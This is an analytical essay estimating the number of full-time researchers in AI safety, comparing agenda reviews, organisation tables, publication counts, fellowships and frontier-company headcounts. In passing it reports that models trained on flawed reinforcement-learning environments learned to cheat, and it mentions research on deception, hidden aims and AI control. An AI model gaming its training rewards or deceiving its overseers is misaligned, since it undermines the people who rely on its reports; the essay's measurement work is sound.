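All five of Nanda's entries are in interpretability: lie detectors, model diffing, monitoring concepts, and the two lists that look like duplicates. He works at Google DeepMind, so a count by organisation includes him once. Steinhardt's entries are more spread out, covering post-training, learning from examples in a prompt, latent knowledge, AI explanations and introspection training. Even a count by organisation might include him twice, because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has one row for his research group and another for Transluce, the interpretability group that Arb Research names alongside him.

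Casper's five entries are unlearning, data filtering, open weights, weapons evaluations and other evaluations. Some of these cover closely related work. For example, the reviewers listed the same paper under both data filtering and open weights. It is about filtering training data to make open models harder to misuse, and its first author, Kyle O'Brien, is also on both lists.

Dividing the low sum of 1,142 by 1.29 gives about 880 people, but this correction is unreliable because the lists are samples of prominent authors. Senior researchers put their names on more papers and are easier for reviewers to recall, so they probably appear on more lists than a junior engineer who spends the year on one project. This makes the 1.29 ratio too high for the whole field.

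Incomplete lists make it too low. Suppose that everyone works on k agendas and that each list includes any given person with probability p, independently of the other lists. The expected number of entries for each person named at least once is

kp / [1 − (1 − p)^k].

For two agendas, this simplifies to 2/(2 − p). If each list includes a fifth of the people on its agenda, the ratio is only 1.11, even though everyone works on two agendas. If each list includes 45%, the ratio is 1.29, as in the review. So the lists are consistent both with most people working on one agenda and with everyone working on two.

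The share of people named varies too much between agendas for a simple correction. The self-replication list has 13 people for an estimated 10–20 FTEs, so it may be nearly complete, while the synthetic data list has eight people for an estimated 50–150 FTEs. The lists also don't record how much time each person spends on an agenda.

### Whether post-training staff count

Iterative alignment is the hardest entry to classify. Arb Research uses the term for adjusting a model's outputs step by step, which post-training teams do at most companies. Its estimate is "more than 500", and adding 500 to McAleese's 604 FTEs would raise his total by 83%, to 1,104. The reviewers' own figure for post-training was about 1,000 in 2023 and more than 1,000 in 2024. The lower figure is probably a more cautious guess, since "more than 500" could still mean 1,000 and half the staff are unlikely to have left while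 AI was growing rapidly.

The best argument for counting people who work on post-training is that their work makes models follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes more capable models as also better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications. If post-training is responsible for much of this improvement, a count that excludes it may omit the people who have done most to align current systems.

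Some papers under iterative alignment would also fit any definition of alignment research. They include work on training models to confess to bad behaviour and on stopping them from flattering users.

Whether the work counts also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. The reviewers summarised the case for iterative alignment as a chain of assumptions, including that models do not develop hidden aims during training and that deception is hard for them to learn. Post-training could solve much of the problem if those assumptions hold for more capable systems, but it may only make models look aligned if they fail. The 2026 essay describes the improvement as too small for the higher stakes of more capable models.

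The case against counting post-training staff is stronger if the aim is to judge how neglected the field is. Companies have to make models follow instructions to sell them, so they would employ most of these staff even if nobody worried about catastrophic risks. These staff also work on coding, tone and general helpfulness. Improving how a model formats spreadsheets is neither safety nor alignment research, even if the training method is the same.

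McAleese effectively excluded them. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he confirmed that his count would omit, for example, a researcher who splits their time between testing models on benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. That is too strict for measuring total effort, because the time spent on alignment methods should count.

Counting only the share of time that general post-training staff spend on work aimed at severe harms would be a fair compromise. If 500 of them spent 10% of their time on it, they would add 50 FTEs to McAleese's total, or 8%. At 25%, they would add 125, or 21%. Nobody seems to have measured this share, so for now it is better to exclude these staff from the main total and give their number separately.

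The names listed under iterative alignment are of little help in estimating how many people work on it. The review divides the agenda into six parts and lists 26 different people across them, ten of whom also appear under other agendas. Most are listed because of published papers, while the estimate of 500 covers company teams whose work often stays private.

### The same agendas in the organisation count

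The two counts give different figures for three agendas, partly because McAleese gave each organisation a single label.

| Agenda | Agenda review | Organisation count |
|---|---|---|
| AI control | 5–50 | 11 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 384–934 (sum of 14 entries) | 122 |

The two estimates for control are compatible. McAleese's 11 FTEs are all at Redwood Research and Luthien, while Arb Research also names the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. McAleese's table lists 135 FTEs at those four, all under other labels. If a tenth of them work on control, McAleese's count rises to about 25. The review's lower bound of 5 looks too low, since the 2024 edition listed 9 FTEs at Redwood alone.

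For chain-of-thought monitoring, the two counts appear to have nobody in common. McAleese's category contains only one group, Geodesic, which the reviewers did not name. They named Aether, a research group that McAleese put under LLM safety, and 13 individuals, several of them at large companies. Seven of the 13 are also listed under other agendas, so if each person divided their time equally among their agendas, the 13 would amount to about 9 FTEs.

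The figure of nine is only illustrative, because the list is incomplete and nobody knows how these people divide their time. Still, it suggests that many researchers work on monitoring as one of several subjects. The top of the review's range, 100, is more believable as a count of contributors than as a measure of full-time work.

Interpretability has the largest absolute gap. Adding all 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs would bring McAleese's total to only 152, less than half of the review's low sum.

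Some people are counted under more than one agenda, which explains part of the difference. The 14 interpretability lists have 125 entries for 102 people, or 1.23 entries per person, and dividing 384 by 1.23 gives about 313. University researchers probably explain much of the rest. The reviewers named unspecified academic groups or grants among the funders of eight of the 14 agendas, whereas McAleese's interpretability category has only two university groups, with 17 FTEs. Some of the gap may also come from overlap that the short lists do not show, or from estimates that are too high.

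The estimate of 100–200 people for reverse engineering alone is close to McAleese's figure, but the two cover different work. McAleese counted everyone at companies such as Goodfire, whatever their method, while the reviewers listed sparse coding, model diffing and a dozen other approaches separately.

### Which agendas are larger

One agenda is reliably larger than another only if the low end of its range is at least as high as the high end of the other's. This is true for 1,180 (59%) of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 agendas with estimates. Many of those pairs involve one of the 18 agendas with at most 10 FTEs. Among the other 46 agendas, only 40% of pairs have a clear order.

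If the ranges are right, reverse engineering, inference-time safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming are each at least as large as every other agenda except synthetic data and iterative alignment. The order of these four is unknown because the ranges for three of them have no upper limit. Synthetic data, sparse coding and monitoring concepts each have at least 50 FTEs, so each is at least as large as any of the 45 agendas that have at most 50.

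Control's range, 5 to 50 FTEs, is too wide to rank it against most other agendas. At 50 it would match the high estimate for sparse coding, but at 5 it would be smaller than game theory for multiple AIs. The ranges establish only that control has at least as many FTEs as brain-like AGI safety, human inductive biases, the learning-theoretic agenda and aligning to context. They don't show which of control, chain-of-thought monitoring and emergent misalignment has the most people working on it.

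The small size of the theoretical agendas is better supported. The high ends of the ranges in the theory section add up to 73 FTEs. Agent foundations has no estimate, but adding McAleese's figure of 8 brings the total to 81, still below the low end of 100 for reverse engineering alone. That margin is narrow, but comparisons with a single theoretical agenda are safer. The high end for natural abstractions, for example, is 10, so either that estimate or the one for reverse engineering could be several times too high or too low without changing which agenda is larger.

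Even a clear order is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Mild optimisation, with a range of 10–50, ranks level with or above natural abstractions, with a range of 1–10. But the real order may well be the reverse, because natural abstractions has five named researchers and ten papers and posts, while mild optimisation has no named researchers and only four papers and posts.

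## Academics, students and part-time researchers

McAleese's total of about 600 technical FTEs leaves out many people who study AI safety at universities or spend only part of their time on it. Estimates that include them can reach the thousands, depending mostly on the definition of safety research and the amount of working time credited to each person.

### The undercount at universities and in China

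A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley raised the main objection to McAleese's 2025 count, which is that it covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Some staff at those organisations do other work, but the researcher expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he had missed people who split their time between safety and other subjects. The researcher replied that he had also missed people who work on safety almost full time but don't call their work AI safety.

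The researcher's estimate of 18 technical FTEs for CHAI, compared with 10 in the table, excludes people listed on the centre's website who work on something else. The table has 15 university groups with a total of 130 FTEs, a little over a fifth of all those it counts. If McAleese underestimated every group by the same proportion as CHAI, they would have 234 FTEs, and his overall total would rise from 604, the figure after he corrected the duplicate row for Apart Research, to about 710. That is probably too high, since people are more likely to report a large error than a small one.

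Counts for broad research centres can instead be too high. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of them work on risks from very advanced AI. Some of that quarter do technical evaluations, so they arguably belong in the technical table.

Correcting the rows for known university groups therefore adds roughly a hundred FTEs. Reaching a total in the thousands would require counting groups that aren't in the table. The CHAI researcher pointed to Chinese groups, including a Beijing institute that presents itself as an AI safety body, and to American "responsible AI" programmes, such as one at Carnegie Mellon, which would qualify under some definitions. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as possible and asked for the names of any he had missed.

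### The figure of "a few thousand"

The best-known higher figure comes from the charity 80,000 Hours, which estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks. It gives no method for this estimate. It also cites McAleese's combined total of 1,100 for technical and non-technical work, and says this may be an undercount for the same reason the CHAI researcher gave.

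The estimate covers much more than alignment. 80,000 Hours includes risks such as small groups seizing power with AI, easier access to biological weapons, wars between great powers, and the treatment of AI systems that may have interests of their own. It repeats the figure in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* and adds that not all of these people work on risks from power-seeking AI. The figure is a headcount rather than a number of FTEs, and it is not limited to researchers, so it may include policy staff and campaigners.

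McAleese's tables have 604 technical FTEs after the correction and 489 non-technical ones. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, he missed about 1,900 people, which is equivalent to about 220 more university groups of the average size in his table (just under 9 FTEs). Technical researchers make up 55% of his total, and the same share of 3,000 would be about 1,660. The share could be higher if the missing people are mostly academics, or lower if they mostly work on the other risks that 80,000 Hours includes.

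Other writers have made the figure sound more precise than it is. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page from December 2025, says 80,000 Hours estimated "several thousand people", including researchers at major labs and in academia, but neither article explains the estimate that way. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* cites 80,000 Hours for its claim that 2,000 to 3,500 people worked full time on AI safety research in 2025. A language model that checked the citation for the wiki in April 2026 rated the claim only partly supported.

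Todd gave a narrower estimate when a reader of his newsletter asked how many people work on each type of risk. For misalignment, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations. This mainly sets an upper limit. Todd is also not an independent source, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours. He said the charity had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but these remain unpublished.

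### Counts of papers

Counting publications is one way to find researchers whose employers are not on any list. The largest such count is *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. It reported about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number grew by 312% over the period, or about 33% a year.

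ETO identified safety research with a trained classifier rather than a fixed list of search terms. Analysts at Georgetown first labelled articles as safety research or not, following a written definition. ETO then built rules, some based on keywords, that labelled many more articles automatically, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. It trained the classifier on those labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

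The definition covers research to ensure that AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes alignment, but also bias, explainability and robustness to unusual inputs. A paper on helping self-driving cars recognise road signs in fog would probably qualify, but McAleese would be unlikely to count its authors. In ETO's newer data, the car-parts maker Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles (93), while OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

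The newer data cover 2019 to 2024 and include 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation, 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles altogether. The increase from 45,000 in the earlier edition does not give a growth rate, because ETO also changed its data. The number of American articles fell from about 13,500 (30% of the earlier total), even though 2024 had replaced 2018, a year with far fewer articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' affiliations, which may explain part of the fall.

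ETO's data support the objection about China. Of the articles it counts, 6,772 (12%) have an author at a Chinese organisation. The number of these articles published each year rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have the second and third most articles of any organisation. Neither is in McAleese's technical table, where the only Chinese entry has 10 FTEs, less than 2% of the total. If his figures for other countries are right and China also has 12% of the FTEs, it has about 80.

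That figure of 80 is only a rough guide. It could be too high if Chinese researchers do more of the robustness work that ETO includes and McAleese mostly doesn't. But it could also be too low, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese and McAleese's figures for other countries are probably too low. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has compiled a more suitable source, a list of papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial Chinese authorship and dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Concordia AI found strong work on robustness and growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse, but less work on interpreting advanced models. Counting the distinct authors on that list would be a better start than taking a percentage of ETO's total.

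McAleese's table also has gaps outside China. It has no row for Georgia Tech, the Technical University of Munich or Microsoft, though all three are among ETO's ten most prolific organisations. It lists no group from India, which has 2,327 articles, nearly as many as the United Kingdom.

Smaller collections give very different numbers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers, including papers on AI ethics, from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. *What holds AI safety together*, a co-authorship analysis, covers only 200 papers, chosen by starting from landmark work and following forums, social media and prominent researchers. Those 200 papers still have 1,815 distinct authors at 363 institutions. That is three times as many authors as McAleese has FTEs.

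### From authors to full-time researchers

Most of those 1,815 people are probably not full-time safety researchers. The papers average at least nine authors, and a long author list can include someone who ran one experiment or gave advice once a month. If a paper with nine authors took 18 months of work in total, the average author spent two months on it, or 0.17 of a year. A doctoral student might have done ten of the 18 months, leaving an average of one month for each of the others. An author with one such paper a year could therefore count for between under 0.1 and nearly 1 FTE.

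Papers are also a poor record of when people worked. A researcher who spends two years on a project may publish nothing in the first year, so a count of that year's authors would miss them. The 200 papers cover many years, so some of their authors have surely left the field.

The table shows how much the total depends on the weight given to an occasional author. The second column gives every author of the 200 papers the same weight. The third counts 30% of them as full-time researchers and applies the weight only to the rest, because McAleese found that about 70% of Alignment Forum authors posted only once in half a year. The last two columns use about 24,800 authors a year, calculated from ETO's average of about 9,300 articles a year and two invented numbers, four authors per article and 1.5 articles per author.

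| FTEs per occasional author | 200 papers, all authors occasional | 200 papers, 30% full-time | ETO's articles, all authors occasional | A tenth of ETO's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 182 | 672 | 2,480 | 248 |
| 0.25 | 454 | 862 | 6,200 | 620 |
| 1 | 1,815 | 1,815 | 24,800 | 2,480 |

Counting each author as a full-time researcher gives a total up to ten times as large as giving each a weight of 0.1. The definition can change the total just as much. If only a tenth of ETO's articles concern severe harm from advanced AI, restricting the definition to that work reduces a total of 6,200 to 620. A figure in the thousands can therefore come from a broad definition with modest weights, or from a narrow definition with everyone counted as full-time.

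A weight of 0.1 to 0.25 seems reasonable for someone whose only link to the field is one paper a year with many co-authors. That would be too low for a first author, who could get a higher weight where the author order is known. The OECD's convention is to leave out people who spend less than about 0.1 of a year on research, which would remove many of the advisers.

### Fellows and students

Fellows are easier to convert, because programmes publish their length. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists the main ones.

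| Programme | Length | FTE-years per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| ERA:AI Fellowship (Cambridge) | 10 weeks | 0.19 |
| MATS (Berkeley and London) | 12 weeks | 0.23 |
| LASR Labs (London) | 13 weeks | 0.25 |
| Astra Fellowship (Berkeley) | 5 months | 0.42 |
| MATS with extension | 12 weeks plus 6–12 months | 0.73–1.23 |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | 0.5–2 |

The next MATS cohort starts in January 2027. *Safety Research & Resources* roughly estimates the programme's capacity at more than 100 researchers a year. With 100 fellows, the 12-week programme would supply about 23 FTE-years. If half the fellows stay on for another six months, the total rises to 48, and if they stay for another full year, it rises to 73. Counting all 100 as full-time researchers would overstate the total in each case, but by much less if extensions are common.

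The MATS Residency, a newer scheme for independent researchers, takes up to 30 people a year. The average number at work is the yearly intake multiplied by the length of stay in years. With 30 people joining each year, the scheme would eventually have 15 residents at any time if everyone stayed six months and 60 if everyone stayed two years.

Some of this time goes to work other than technical alignment research. Some ERA fellows work on governance, and some Astra fellows use the fellowship to found organisations. ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches engineering skills, so its participants are students and should count as zero. Hackathons add very little. Apart Research's three-day hackathon in November 2026 would contribute only 1.5 FTEs even with 100 participants, assuming a working year of 200 days.

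University students need an estimate of how they divide the year. Take an invented group with a professor who spends a fifth of their time on safety research, four doctoral students who spend four days a week on it and teach on the fifth, and three master's students who each write a full-time thesis for six months. The total is

0.2 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.9 FTEs,

although the group's website would show eight people. For student clubs the gap is wider. McAleese gave Harvard's AI Safety Student Team 5 FTEs, which would take 25 students if each spent one day a week on research.

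The same person can also appear in several places within a year. Suppose a fellow spends the first 12 weeks at MATS, the next 26 on an extension with a mentor's group at Redwood Research, and the last 14 as an employee of METR. The fellow should count as 0.23 FTE at MATS, 0.50 at Redwood and 0.27 at METR, for a total of one. Someone who collected names from all three organisations would count the fellow three times, and could add a fourth entry from the author list of a paper the fellow published that autumn. Fellows can also be counted again through the organisation that hosts their programme, since LASR Labs works out of the London Initiative for Safe AI and Astra is at Constellation, and both hosts have their own rows in McAleese's table.

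Counting people on a single date avoids most of this double counting, as long as the counter lists each fellow under either their programme or their mentor's group, not both. A counter who has names can remove duplicates. McAleese's 2025 table gives only a number for each organisation, so readers can't tell how many of MATS's 20 FTEs are also counted in another row.

### Organisers at training bodies

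In McAleese's corrected table, the four training and hosting organisations have 78 FTEs: 30 at Apart Research, 20 at MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for Safe AI. He set Apart's figure at 30 when he removed its duplicate row. He did not say how many of the 78 are researchers and how many organise programmes, raise money or run offices. Removing all of them would lower the corrected total from 604 to 526, and removing half would lower it to 565.

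The figure of 20 for MATS could be the fellows' research time, since 100 fellows would supply 23 FTE-years in 12 weeks, but it could also plausibly be the number of permanent staff. If it refers to staff who do no research, the row should be zero and the fellows should be added separately. The total would barely change, but the table currently would include the wrong people, which would matter to anyone using it to estimate the number of experienced researchers.

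Research managers are harder to classify. Some help fellows design experiments and interpret results, which is research, while others mainly keep projects on schedule. As with university teachers, a sensible count includes only the share of their time spent on research.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Adding more lists never shows how many people are still missing. The ecologists' method, known as capture-recapture, estimates the size of the field, N, from the m names that two lists share:

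N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

A list of n₁ of the field's N people should include about n₁/N of the n₂ people on an independent second list.

In a made-up example, one list has 360 people, another has 400, and 72 people are on both. The estimated total is 360 × 400 / 72 = 2,000 people. The two lists contain 688 different people, so about 1,300 would be on neither.

The estimate can be far too low when the same people tend to be on both lists. For example, a hypothetical field might have 2,000 people, with 500 in the community around the safety forums and 1,500 academics outside it. One list comes from forum posts and the other from well-known papers.

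| | People | On the forum list | On the paper list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum community | 500 | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) | 150 |
| Other academics | 1,500 | 60 (4%) | 150 (10%) | 6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 360 | 400 | 156 |

Within each group, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Yet the combined estimate is 360 × 400 / 156, or about 920, less than half the true number. The estimate is too low because members of the forum community dominate both lists, so the overlap is large and the lists look more complete than they are.

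Real lists of safety researchers probably have this problem. The collection behind *What holds AI safety together* started from landmark papers and drew on two safety forums. Its compilers checked it against reading lists from one of those forums and from CHAI. Arb Research also searched forum posts for its 2025 review and added the papers of known safety researchers. It would be easy to compare the 1,815 authors with the 392 names in that review, but many people would be on both lists because the compilers looked in the same places.

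Estimating each group separately removes the bias in the invented example. The estimates are 300 × 250 / 150 = 500 for the forum community and 60 × 150 / 6 = 1,500 for the other academics, which are the true numbers. But the estimate for academics depends on only six shared names. With three shared names it would be 3,000, and with nine it would be 1,000, so chance alone could change the total by a thousand or more.

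Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one list covers mostly company staff and the other mostly academics, few names will match even when both lists are nearly complete. Different spellings of a name also reduce the number of matches, as does a gap in time between the lists, because people join and leave the field in the meantime. The method also can't correct a loose definition, so if both lists include researchers on self-driving cars, the estimate will too.

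A useful test would need a second list from outside the forums, such as grant records, university theses or conference papers chosen by subject. Both lists would have to cover the same year and use the same definition. The test would estimate the number of people, but finding out how much of that year they spent on safety research would still require surveying a sample of them.

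## Counts of safety staff at frontier companies, 2026

Safety staff at frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models, are especially hard to count from outside because the companies keep much of their research private and do not say how many people they employ on safety. McAleese estimated in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the equivalent of 85 full-time staff in technical safety between them. In March 2026, a search of public profiles and websites found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI.

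### The Glass.ai count

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for staff figures. When they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to look for safety staff instead. According to the reprint of her column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, at most 3.4% of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Olson (2026) called the result a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

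Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, to include aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. The firm also counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults.

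The figure of 373 is therefore probably higher than the number of alignment researchers. Some of these people work on ordinary computer security, which companies would need even if their models were perfectly aligned. Bug-bounty participants are often outsiders who occasionally report a fault, so they may be neither full-time nor among the 11,000 employees. Each fellow also counts as a whole person despite working only part of the year.

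Other errors make the figure too low. The search could easily miss researchers who have no public profile or whose profile gives only a job title, and Olson acknowledged that it probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low, but none supplied its own figure. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of the work of all its key teams. xAI did not reply.

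Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since safety work done outside the safety teams also adds FTEs, though the companies have an obvious interest in a higher number. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives an example. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models by reward, for roughly a month. It had found that models trained on flawed environments could learn to cheat, and that this contributed to misaligned behaviour more widely. During the freeze, the people responsible for the environments tested and repaired them.

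Someone who normally writes coding tasks for training would not appear on a list of safety staff, but that month's repairs arguably count as alignment work. Anthropic did not say how many people took part. If 60 people had spent the whole month on it, their work would equal 5 FTEs over the year. Such work could add up to a substantial amount across a company, but without a figure from Anthropic, outsiders cannot tell whether the true total is 130 or 300.

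### Using the 373 in McAleese's total

McAleese's 85 FTEs consist of 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Replacing them with Glass.ai's 373 gives

604 − 85 + 373 = 892,

an increase of 48%. The sum mixes two kinds of count. McAleese estimated FTEs in technical safety research in September 2025, while Glass.ai counted people in a much wider range of jobs six months later. The 373 also includes xAI, which is not one of the three companies whose staff it replaces.

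Anthropic is the only company with a figure in both counts. Replacing only McAleese's figure for Anthropic with the one from the other count raises McAleese's total from 604 to 683. This avoids mixing companies, but the two counts still use different definitions.

Olson gave no breakdown of the other 254 people. Few of them are likely to work at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If nearly all of them work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Glass.ai's count for those two companies is more than five times McAleese's count of 45, while its count for Anthropic is three times McAleese's.

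McAleese's estimates of 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI look too low. Arb Research's 2025 agenda review lists 29 people at Google DeepMind and 17 at OpenAI under the heading "some names", and these lists are not meant to be complete. However, some of the people listed may spend little of their time on safety research.

To use the Glass.ai count properly, one would need to know two things. The first is the share p of the 373 who do technical safety research as McAleese defined it. The second is the coverage c, the share of all such researchers at the four companies whom Glass.ai found. If everyone works full time, the number of researchers is 373p/c, and the corrected total is

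519 + 373p/c,

where 519 is McAleese's total without the three companies.

| Share of the 373 who fit the definition | Glass.ai found all such researchers | It found 75% | It found 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 612 | 643 | 706 |
| 50% | 706 | 768 | 892 |
| 75% | 799 | 892 | 1,079 |

McAleese's total of 604 would be right only if p/c were about 23%, where p is the share of people on Glass.ai's list who do technical safety research and c is the share of all such researchers that the firm found. If Glass.ai found all of them, fewer than one in four people on its list would do that research. The total of 892 could also be right by accident, for example if both shares were 50%. Nobody has published either share, but a figure somewhat above 604 seems more likely than one below it.

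### Safety staff as a share of each company

Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up at most 5% of all staff at Anthropic, 3% at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2% at Meta and 1% at xAI. A company with a limit of 5% could have a share of only 1%, so the limits are weak evidence of how the companies rank.

The limits and the Glass.ai count are only just compatible. For 119 people to be less than 5% of Anthropic's staff, the company must have more than 2,380 employees. For the other 254 to be less than 3% of the staff at the remaining three companies, those companies must have more than about 8,470 between them. The combined minimum is about 10,850, slightly below the total of more than 11,000 that Olson reported, and xAI's lower limit raises that minimum further. If both sources are right, the companies' shares of safety staff are close to the limits under Glass.ai's wide definition,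 and the shares for technical safety researchers alone would be well below them.

A company's safety share can also fall while its safety team stays the same size. Epoch AI analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic over about a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 3.3%. The share is useful for judging a company's priorities but is a poor measure of how much safety research it does.

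Publications offer another way to estimate the share. Finke used a language model in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's, and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell over time, while OpenAI's rose. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the search missed.

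Another commenter objected that the companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the total used to calculate the safety share is incomplete. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides effort on its main models. Finke suggested weighting papers by their number of authors, which would come closer to counting people but would still miss unpublished work.

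### What the team lists reveal about agendas

The companies' teams are fairly well known, but dividing staff among research agendas also requires the size of each team. Arb Research listed 13 teams at Anthropic, including scalable alignment under Jan Leike, alignment evaluations under Sam Bowman, interpretability under Chris Olah and control under Ethan Perez. It found separate teams at Google DeepMind for interpretability, for overseeing AI systems with AI assistance, and for control and alignment evaluations. OpenAI's Safety Systems group included teams for interpretability, oversight and robustness.

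Arb Research gave no sizes for these teams. Dividing Glass.ai's count of 119 by Anthropic's 13 teams gives an average of about nine people per team, but an established interpretability team could easily be several times the size of a new one. The 13 include the trust and safety, societal impacts and model welfare teams, which mostly do not do technical alignment research.

The lists show that an agenda has staff at a company, which helps to find errors in counts that give each company one label. They don't show whether Anthropic has more people working on interpretability or on control. They are even less informative for Meta, which had integrated safety into its capabilities research, according to Arb Research, though it also had an alignment team in its research division. Arb Research found two teams at xAI, nominally focused on misuse.

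Olson reported in her column that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page set of moral guidelines for its model Claude. Work on such documents is a small agenda, and Arb Research had no FTE estimate for it. Other people also have to train Claude to follow the guidelines and test whether it does, so counting only the main author would understate the whole effort.

### Reorganisations

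The size of OpenAI's mission alignment team became public in February 2026, when news broke that the company had disbanded it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Data Phoenix put the team's size at six or seven.

Despite its name, the Mission Alignment team probably did little or no technical alignment research. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. Its work included explaining that mission to employees and the public, and checking that the company's operations were consistent with it. A count of the members of every OpenAI team with "alignment" in its name would have included these seven people before the change but not after it. Seven is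 almost half of McAleese's estimate for OpenAI, so the drop could have been mistaken for a large cut in alignment research.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

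TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and no one disputed how the work was divided by subject. A count based on team names might remove the whole Preparedness team from the evaluations total, while a count based on asking people what they worked on might show no change. Neither count would show whether the new arrangement weakens OpenAI's ability to stop a dangerous release.

Departures do change the count. TNW reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left when the company moved safety back into its research division in July, and that Achiam had also left. Heidecke is the first person on Arb Research's list for OpenAI, so anyone using that list in late 2026 would have to remove him but keep the Preparedness staff who had only changed teams.

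Anthropic wrote in August that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of an effort that began in early April. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Glass.ai's definition of safety includes security. If Anthropic had published a count on 1 May using that definition, and all 150 engineers had qualified, its safety staff would have risen from 119 to 269. By July most of the increase would have disappeared. Glass.ai might have missed the increase even if it had searched again, because few people update their LinkedIn profiles for a temporary assignment.

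In this case the engineers' work did change, but to security rather than alignment research. Tightening access to a company's computers can stop someone stealing a model and help contain a model that misbehaves, but it doesn't change the model's aims. The headcount also overstates the amount of security work. If the 150 engineers were away from their usual jobs for three months, they contributed about 38 FTEs over the year.

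### Research by AI agents

Counts of people leave out the research that AI agents do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents that devised and tested training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. According to Anthropic, Claude's methods for reducing deception closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. The comparison favours Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. In a separate test, Claude tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early version of a more capable Claude model. A headcount would include the paper's three authors but none of the agents' work, and there is no accepted way to convert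 agent runs into FTEs. People also have to check the agents' results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argued that automated research could produce dangerously misleading safety assessments, partly because many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. A headcount would treat a team of ten that uses agents heavily as equal to a team of ten in 2022, although the newer team may run far more experiments and have less time to examine each one.
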